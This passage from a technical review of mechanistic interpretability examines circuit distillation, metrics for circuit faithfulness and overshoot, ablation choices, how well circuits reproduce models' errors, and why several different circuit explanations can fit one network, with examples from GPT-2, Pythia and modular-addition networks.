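| BERT and DistilBERT, numbers | 0.887 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not its student), numbers | 0.765 | 6.29 |

The BERT pair had a smaller performance gap than the GPT-2 pair on the number task but a lower alignment score. Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance isn't a reliable sign of similar computation.

The alignment score also has a serious weakness, because it can be high even when the student can't do the task. On indirect object identification, DistilGPT2 slightly favored the wrong name on average, yet its alignment with GPT-2 was 0.918. One reason is that the score averages over all components with equal weight. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers. If the eight most important had nothing in common with the student's and all the others matched perfectly, the score would still be about 0.95.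 An unrelated model also gets 0.765, which makes a score above 0.9 less impressive.

### Training the student to match a circuit

Developers can make matching the teacher's mechanism part of the student's training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace did this in *Circuit Distillation* (2025), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and answering questions about what a character believes, such as where Sarah will think her book is if Tom moved it while she was away.

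They point out that directly comparing activation vectors from different networks is not inherently meaningful, because two networks can represent the same information in differently rotated spaces. They used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead. It measures how similar each pair of inputs looks to a teacher head, does the same for a student head, and compares the two patterns. A value of 1 means the patterns are the same. The training loss is

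$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{c}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}_c\big),$$

where the task loss trains the student on the teacher's answers and the sum covers pairs of heads from the relevant circuit. Only 11% to 15% of the student's heads changed during training.

| 3-billion-parameter student | Box task | Belief task |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 72% | 58% |
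| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| The same, plus CKA with random pairs | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus CKA with whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| The same, plus CKA with matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism carried over, so they tested the 1-billion-parameter student on new prompts from the box task. Average CKA between matched heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone. The rise is partly expected, because the training rewarded higher CKA.

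A better test is whether the matched heads have similar effects on the output. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with its value from another prompt and ranked the heads by how this affected the output. The rank correlation between student and teacher rose from 0.18 to 0.55 after circuit distillation, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. Circuit distillation made the student's mechanism more like the teacher's, but large differences remained.

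The method for pairing heads is also crude. Wadhwa and colleagues measure the effect of ablating a head in either model relative to the student's normal accuracy. This shared baseline cancels out when the effects are compared, so the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy. If both models score 70% after ablation, removing the teacher's head could have lowered its accuracy by 15 points and removing the student's head by only 2.

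Circuit distillation can produce a smaller model with a mechanism more similar to the teacher's. But it also requires a known circuit in the teacher, so it can't be used to discover that circuit.

### Explaining a teacher through its student

The easiest check is whether the student agrees with its teacher on the distillation data. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to agree elsewhere. The training record also matters, because if the labels had a high weight or the teacher had memorised its training data, training would have done little to make the student resemble this teacher in particular.

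The next step is to measure the student's agreement with the teacher on new inputs, separately for the teacher's correct answers and its errors, and to report the levels as well as the gains. The student should clearly beat three controls of the same size: a network trained only on labels, a student of a uniform teacher and a student of an independent teacher. The researcher can then move on to edited inputs, but if the student doesn't clearly beat the controls, its agreement probably reflects general competence at the task.

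Examining the student's components is worthwhile only after that. Any component found is a hypothesis about the teacher, which the researcher has to test by finding the corresponding quantity in the teacher and changing it. The researcher should also look for teacher components with no counterpart in the student, since distillation may have dropped the ones that cause the teacher's errors. If only the teacher's outputs are available, the researcher can't do either, and the student can support predictions about the teacher's answers but not claims about how the teacher computes them.

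## Judging a circuit

A circuit's components normally receive signals from the parts of the original model that the circuit leaves out. To run the circuit, a researcher has to replace these signals, and the choice of replacement affects what the circuit computes.

### Replacing the rest of the model

Researchers define a circuit as a set of either components (*nodes*) or connections between components (*edges*). To test it, they run the whole model but ablate the signals outside the circuit, replacing them with zero, a mean, a value resampled from another input, or a learned constant. For resampling, they often use an input that keeps the sentence but changes the information the task depends on. They fit the learned constant to keep the ablated model's output as close as possible to the original's. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge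 changes only what one later component receives.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-3)$, where $u$ comes from inside the circuit and $v$ from outside. Half of all inputs give $v=0$, and the other half give $v=4$. For an input with $u=2$ and $v=4$, the neuron outputs 3 in the original model. Replacing $v$ with zero gives 0, replacing it with its mean gives 1, and resampling it from another input gives 0 or 3, although the neuron's weights are the same in every case. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect *context distortion*.

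*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement can lower performance. It deletes information about the input, which is the purpose of ablation. It can also insert misleading information, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson introduced the learned constants to reduce this second effect. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, replacing a typical component with its learned constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using resampled values, and 33% as much as using the mean. Like the other replacements, the constant contains no information about the input, so most of the damage from the others came from misleading signals.

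### Normalised faithfulness

*Normalised faithfulness*, $F$, compares the circuit's average task score with the original model's:

$$F = \frac{\bar m_C - \bar m_\varnothing}{\bar m_M - \bar m_\varnothing}.$$

Here $\bar m_C$ is the circuit's average score, $\bar m_M$ is the original model's, and $\bar m_\varnothing$ is the score when every component is ablated. The score is usually the logit difference. $F$ is 0 when the circuit's average equals the fully ablated model's and 1 when it equals the original model's. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit is a ratio that leaves out $\bar m_\varnothing$.

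An $F$ of 1 requires only that the averages match. In this invented example, a positive logit difference means a correct answer:

| Input | Original model | Circuit | Fully ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The circuit's $F$ is exactly 1, but the circuit matches the original on only one input. It is 2 below the original on the first input and 2 above it on the third, where the circuit answers correctly and the original doesn't.

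The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Dividing the circuit's value by the original's on each input gives 0.5, 1 and −1, which average only 0.17. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared the two orders for the IOI circuit and got substantially higher scores when they divided first. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the original's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

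Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the circuit's score. Using resampled values lowered the score, as did ablating the excluded heads at every position in the sentence rather than restricting each head in the circuit to its specified positions. Miller and colleagues considered edge ablation at specified positions the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

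They also showed that the correct circuit can depend on which values replace the removed ones. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. One connection supplied only the positions of the tokens, which were the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automated methods that searched with resampled values had seemed to miss part of the circuit because researchers had judged them against the circuit needed under zero ablation. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit needed under resampling.

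### Overshoot

An $F$ above 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the original model does. This can happen when ablation removes components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has such components, including heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an $F$ of 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model. As the circuit grew, $F$ approached 1, though not steadily. A circuit with an $F$ above 1, like a proxy that is more accurate than the original model, leaves out something that affects the original's answers.

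Whether overshoot counts against a circuit depends on the purpose of the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted to find components that help the model perform a task, and others wanted every component that affects its behaviour, including the harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, where $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$:

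$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-F(k)|\,dk.$$

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher when circuits perform better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from the model, and 0 is best. If $F$ is 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits always match the model, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

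The difference is large in practice. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. CPR is an average of $F$ over circuit sizes, so 5.6 means that the circuits overshot the original several times over. The method was trained to maximize the logit difference, so training rewarded increases even past the original's value. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a very high $F$ at some sizes can hide values below 1 at others.

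*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the published circuits of the leaderboard's top method with those from its own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. The reported totals imply an average CMD of about 0.92 for the top method and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A random ranking of components would score about 0.75 if its circuits did nothing until they contained half the model. The top method, which had the highest CPR, therefore did worse than random selection on CMD, mostly because of overshoot. But its circuits also recovered performance at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's did, and they scored better than JuntaLearner's on a measure that ignored overshoot and gave small circuits more weight.

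Small circuits have little effect on either benchmark score. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model, where almost any selection works, so it is better to look at the whole curve than at either score.

### Removing the circuit instead

A circuit that can perform a task may not be the one the model depends on, since other components might do the same job. Researchers can test this by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports this test, called *completeness*, alongside $F$. Completeness uses the same scale as $F$, and its ideal value is 0, which means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything.

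Backup components complicate the test. In GPT-2 small, a few main heads normally copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads take over when the main heads are ablated. The usual scoring method ranked the two groups in the wrong order when Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied it, giving the main heads an effect of 0.14 on the logit difference and the backups 0.74. When they also held some later components at their normal values so that those components couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

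Removing a circuit can also damage functions that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, one widely used method matched the best method on damage to the target for four of five tasks. After the subtraction, its score was negative for three of the five, meaning that removing each of those circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average, than its target task.

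### Circuits that lose the model's errors

The fullest test of whether circuits reproduce a model's errors comes from Zhang and colleagues, who applied it to one manual circuit and three automated methods on IOI. ACDC removes edges one at a time if the output hardly changes. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. All three try to match the model's output probabilities, including on prompts it gets wrong. The results under mean ablation were:

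| Circuit | Size | $F$ | Agreement on correct answers | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Someone who looked only at $F$ would probably accept the manual circuit, even though it answers correctly on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. These errors are only 0.9% of prompts, so correcting them hardly affects an average. Overshoot probably contributes to the results for ACDC and Edge Pruning, because raising the logit difference turns narrow errors into correct answers. It can't explain the manual circuit's result, because that circuit has an $F$ below 1.

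These figures also depend on the replacement value. With resampled values, the manual circuit's $F$ fell to 0.644 while its error agreement rose to 40.6%. That rise may reflect noise rather than better reproduction of the errors. With only two possible answers, noise alone would move agreement on both errors and correct answers towards 50%, and agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. With learned constants, the manual circuit's error agreement fell to 10.0%.

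One possible reason is that the search methods are given too few errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also used a set of hard science questions, on which Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors, so the rarity of errors explains only part of the problem.

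### Repairing the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the manual circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at one position in the sentence. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised lost correct answers and extra parts. It selected 63 additions, which they tested on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong.

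| Version of the circuit | Error agreement |
|---|---|
| Original manual circuit | 14.2% |
| With a constant bias towards the wrong name | 20.4% |
| With random additions of the same kind (median) | 29.3% |
| With the 63 selected additions | 75.1% |

The selected additions lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. The bias was set to lower agreement by the same amount, so the additions did much more than push every answer towards the wrong name. They also beat the best random set, which reached 41.3%. However, the repaired circuit has more than three times as many parts as the original and still misses a quarter of the errors.

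With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 of the model's errors, which Zhang and colleagues used to trace the two computations that lead GPT-2 small to the wrong name. In the first, information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone, alters the signal from layers 7 and 8 about the repeated name. Later heads then attend more to that name and copy it. When they inserted only the altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

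The correct name returned on 107 prompts when the information that the added heads read from the object's position was replaced with information from the same sentence about a snack. Holding the signal from layers 7 and 8 fixed during the replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through that signal, though the experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters.

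The second computation starts at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents this name, which changes the keys that later heads use to find it. As a result, heads that promote a name retrieve the correct one less, and heads that suppress a name retrieve it more. Copying only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none.

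Earlier work had suggested that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched a million pairs of IOI prompts and replacement prompts for the largest differences between the circuit's output and the model's. Many of the worst cases mentioned a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

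### When the gap shrinks or disappears

The IOI results don't hold for every circuit. After margin matching, the manual IOI circuit still kept 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the errors under mean ablation, but on science questions matching shrank several of the gaps.

Some circuits showed no gap on the docstring task, which is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The small model that Zhang and colleagues used gets about 35% of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a 500-edge circuit from EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, while the manual circuit, with eight heads, reproduced 35.8% of the errors and 77.1% of the correct answers. Over all prompts, the EAP-IG circuit agreed with the model 67% of the time and the manual circuit 62%. $F$ was 0.651 for the EAP-IG circuit and 1.017 for the manual one,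 so choosing the circuit with $F$ closer to 1 would have meant choosing the one that agreed with the model less often.

Resampling reduced the manual docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, but mainly because its agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

Adjusting the logits can also raise agreement without repairing the circuit. Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to each answer option's logit for a circuit from Qwen-2.5 0.5B, leaving the circuit's internal computation unchanged. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. Better error agreement is therefore evidence of a recovered mechanism only if a simple correction to the output can't produce the same improvement.

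### Choosing the worse of two circuits

Even a poor score might still be useful for choosing between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. Let $Q$ be the share of new prompts on which a circuit gives the original model's answer, right or wrong, with resampled values outside the circuit. If $B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse, a faithfulness score $S$ *misranks* the pair when

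$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad S(W) > S(B).$$

For $S$, they mainly used the negative KL divergence between the original's output probabilities and the circuit's, so a higher score means a closer match. They ran four search methods 30 times each on IOI, docstring and two other tasks with previously studied circuits. On one of these tasks, where the model completes a range of years, $Q$ counted valid answers instead of agreement.

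| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The score is informative, because random choice would misrank about half of the pairs, apart from ties. The losses are also small, so some of these misrankings may be sampling noise. Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ on 100 prompts, each with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point is three runs out of 300.

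Other results are harder to attribute to noise. Across all three kinds of replacement, scores based on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favored the worse circuit in 1,354 comparisons, and in 144 of these the loss was at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by randomly swapping parts of known ones. On the year task, scoring these with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Part of that result reflects the difference between zero ablation and resampling, because $Q$ always uses resampled values. Still, the zero-ablation score predicted the circuits' behavior under resampling no better than chance.

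To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the misranking appeared on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored some of the original model's signals on connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, counting a selection as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both sets.

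They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence about how often they are the main cause, because 50 attempts give many chances of success and restored signals can supply information that the circuit would never compute. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

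$Q$ measures only behaviour, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so the circuit with the higher $Q$ may not be the better explanation.

### The order of checks

1. **Choose the replacement before scoring the circuit.** A circuit defined by edges needs edge ablation, and one defined at particular positions needs ablation that respects them. Repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, and don't rely on zero ablation alone.
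2. **Plot $F$ against circuit size.** Include random circuits of the same sizes, and treat a value of 1.3 as a mismatch, just like 0.7.
3. **Measure agreement separately on the model's correct answers and its errors.** If agreement on errors is low, match the margins. If it is high, check whether shifting the logits of a simpler circuit does as well.
4. **Read the prompts with the largest KL divergence.** A shared theme may point to a missing part. The calculations of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how many prompts this takes. With 1,282 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.
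5. **Ablate the circuit itself.** The model should lose the task but keep its other abilities. If it keeps the task, look for backups.
6. **Test what each part is supposed to represent.** In *causal scrubbing*, researchers replace a value inside the circuit with one from another input that should mean the same thing according to their explanation. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early results, even part of this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

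## When several different explanations pass the same tests

More than one circuit can pass all of these checks. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. To test whether explanations are identifiable, they studied networks small enough to search exhaustively.

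### Counting the explanations of a small network

The networks computed logical functions of two inputs, such as XOR (exactly one is true). One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in it, ran each one alone and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They also started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They counted a match only if the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

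In this network, 85 circuits worked perfectly, with an average of 536 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. A search in the other direction, starting from formulas and looking for places they fit in the network, tested only two formulas. Both fit, in 159 ways altogether. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula search. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading.

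Many of the readings differ only in cases that never arise. Suppose one neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and another computes NOR (true only when both inputs are false). The NAND neuron can't be false while the NOR neuron is true, so running the circuit on ordinary inputs can't reveal how the next neuron would respond to that combination. In one circuit, that next neuron could therefore be read as negating the NAND neuron's value or as computing NOR of both neurons' values. An interchange intervention can create the missing combination by copying the NAND neuron's value from a run where both inputs are true into a run where both are false.

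The formula search, which used interventions, was more selective. In another network of the same size, only four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed. Two of them were

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big).$$

These formulas fit the same pairs of neurons, with true and false swapped. The other two add a redundant step. All four first compute whether both inputs are true and whether at least one is. Detecting "A but not B" first would be a different method, and no formula that does this passed. Whether this network has one explanation or four therefore depends on which differences between formulas count.

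### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second one that avoids the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 by penalizing every edge reused from an earlier circuit. They zero-ablated everything outside each circuit, so the circuit had to work alone.

On indirect object identification (IOI), Chen and colleagues found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1% (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit). They call this close to chance. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at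 least 91% accurate.

One explanation is that a model's output is approximately a sum of many small contributions, and different sets of contributions can have the same total. If four edges add 5, 4, 3 and 2 to the logit difference, the 5 and the 2 give 7, and so do the 4 and the 3. With thousands of edges, such matches are almost unavoidable. The totals don't even have to be equal, because a circuit only has to produce the right decision.

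However, the circuits found in 20 searches on IOI all shared 11 edges, whereas 20 random sets of edges the same size as the circuits would almost never share even one. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three that were still 86.7% accurate. These three edges run from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output.

The three-edge circuit probably favors the correct name by lowering the repeated name's logit more. Wang and colleagues had found that the head it uses normally lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit supplies no information to the head's queries or keys, so the head has to spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and a name that occurs twice gets twice the weight. GPT-2 small normally directs this attention using a signal about which name is repeated, so a circuit can do the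 task alone without showing how the full model does it.

Chen and colleagues selected and compared these circuits mainly by task accuracy, and a stricter target seems to leave fewer candidates. When they repeated one search method with different random seeds, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% if the search rewarded only correct answers and 34.0% if it rewarded matching the full model's output probabilities. They attribute the difference to edges that preserve the general output and aren't specific to the task. But someone who wants to explain the original model's answers, including its errors, may need those edges.

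### Contradictory reports from defensible settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would report the same thing. The question matters for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

Mahale varied seven choices in a search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the score and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominate.

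The explanations from two randomly chosen analyses differed 73.2% of the time. The most common explanation, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a large circuit mainly in early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was a small circuit mainly in late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same score lowered the rate of disagreement only to 59.4%.

The median overlap between circuits was 4%, but this figure is misleading because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so the two couldn't overlap by more than 4% even if the larger one contained all of the smaller one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the layers named in the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. This is a fairer measure of the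 instability, and it is still high for statements a company might file with a regulator.

Mahale also reports an error consistency (kappa) of 0.015 between circuits and concludes that they are not one mechanism in different forms, which is too strong a conclusion. Average accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes, close to chance for a choice between two names, and random guesses have a kappa of about 0 with any other set of answers. Kappa was also below 0.05 at sizes where accuracy was high, which is stronger evidence. But the analyses used different ablations, and the choice of ablation affects which errors a circuit makes.

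### Different circuits, same computation

Suppose two attention heads write the same signal, and either is enough for the later layers. A search that removes one edge at a time can drop either head, but then it has to keep the other. Two searches may therefore return different heads for the same step. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, a method of this kind, repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

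In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect different computations. They used ACDC to search for circuits in five Pythia models performing a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

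In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6%, but circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from the search itself. The researchers then added the edges found in only one condition to the edges found in all five. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the extra edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. If the extra edges had been part of a mechanism for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

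To check that this test could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules.

| | Copying, five Pythia models | Two trained rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 38–79% | 79% |
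| Overlap between conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Share of the benefit that carried over to other conditions | 81–97% | −6% |

This control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing. Overlap alone would not have been enough, because the largest Pythia model had 37% overlap and a shared computation, while the small transformers had 21% overlap and two different computations.

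Two other results are weaker evidence. Copying the residual stream between prompts from different bands moved the answer as reliably as copying it within a band. But in the two 24-layer models, the researchers report this for layers 21 and 23, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. If so, the patch would work however the model found it. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, but because the circuits are about 88% to 96% accurate, unrelated errors would produce nearly the same range.

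These results don't settle whether the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found share a mechanism. They found those circuits with a search designed to avoid overlap. Interchange interventions inside both circuits would test for a shared mechanism more directly.

### What counts as the same mechanism

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. Insertion sort and merge sort are only weakly equivalent. To judge whether a neural network is strongly equivalent to another system, someone first has to decide which of the network's details belong to its algorithm.

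Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Both place the numbers on a circle. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice contains it. This works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the logits are

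$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, $w$ is 30°, and 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 10 + 4 all give 2. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 each time, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.87 and 0. It fails on 10 + 4 because the two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre.

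The trained networks used 59 numbers, so no two points on a circle were exactly opposite, and they combined several circles with different spacings so that each compensated for inputs the others handled poorly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in one network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Another network, with a standard attention layer, behaved more like the clock algorithm. The two algorithms can therefore give the same answers with different patterns of confidence.

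Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the same two trained networks and concluded that both run the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same spacing and looked at the inputs to each group. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, and the inputs formed the disc expected of the pizza version. They argue that the clock version is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

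*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares the networks at a more abstract level. In both networks, each group of neurons favors a set of regularly spaced answers, and together the groups pick out a single answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. The difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits can still be real, so the networks may use the same general method but carry it out differently.

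*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if their implementations are equivalent, and compares internal representations without first identifying the algorithm. Researchers who do name an algorithm should list its intermediate quantities before comparing networks, because otherwise they can too easily choose a level of detail afterwards at which the networks match or differ.

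### Differences that never reach the output

Some researchers care about a difference between two explanations only if it leads to different predictions on new inputs. Their strongest argument is that every explanation leaves something out, so it should be judged by what people can do with it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, citing classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can use either one without rejecting the other. If thousands of circuits predict a network's answers equally well, looking for the single true one may be a waste of time.

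Others, including Lange on the Boolean transcoder, hold that an explanation of a network's steps is false if it gets the steps wrong, even if the outputs always match. The best argument for this view is that a network's intermediate values are observable. If an explanation claims that a layer combines four earlier results, and the layer never reads them, the claim is false in the same way as a wrong prediction about the output. Nobody can test every input to a language model, so the claim that the outputs always match is a guess. Knowing the steps gives a reason to expect the match to continue on untested inputs.

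Much of the disagreement disappears if we also test what each explanation predicts about interventions. The two XOR formulas that differ only in what they call true and false give matching results for every input and every corresponding intervention, so it doesn't matter which one we choose. The sorting programs give the same output for every input but behave differently when someone overwrites a stored list. That difference matters mainly to people who want to modify the program rather than just sort lists with it.

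| Use of the explanation | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Predicting answers to familiar kinds of input | The original model's answers, including its errors |
| Predicting answers to unfamiliar inputs | The original's responses to relevant changes in the input |
| Editing or steering the model | The effects of interventions at the places to be changed |
| Ruling out a harmful mechanism | Every route to the harmful behaviour |
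| Describing how the model computes an answer | The intermediate steps, at a stated level of detail |

Location matters for editing even when two circuits run the same algorithm. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how steering a circuit will affect templates that weren't used to find it. Redundancy, where a model has several circuits for one task, is an even bigger problem for ruling out harm, because finding one harmless circuit doesn't show that the model has no other way to do the task.

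Regulators also need different analysts to reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses produce it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, but only about 40% of analyses produced the most common statement. A statement that met the threshold could still be false, because analysts whose methods share a flaw can all agree on the wrong mechanism.
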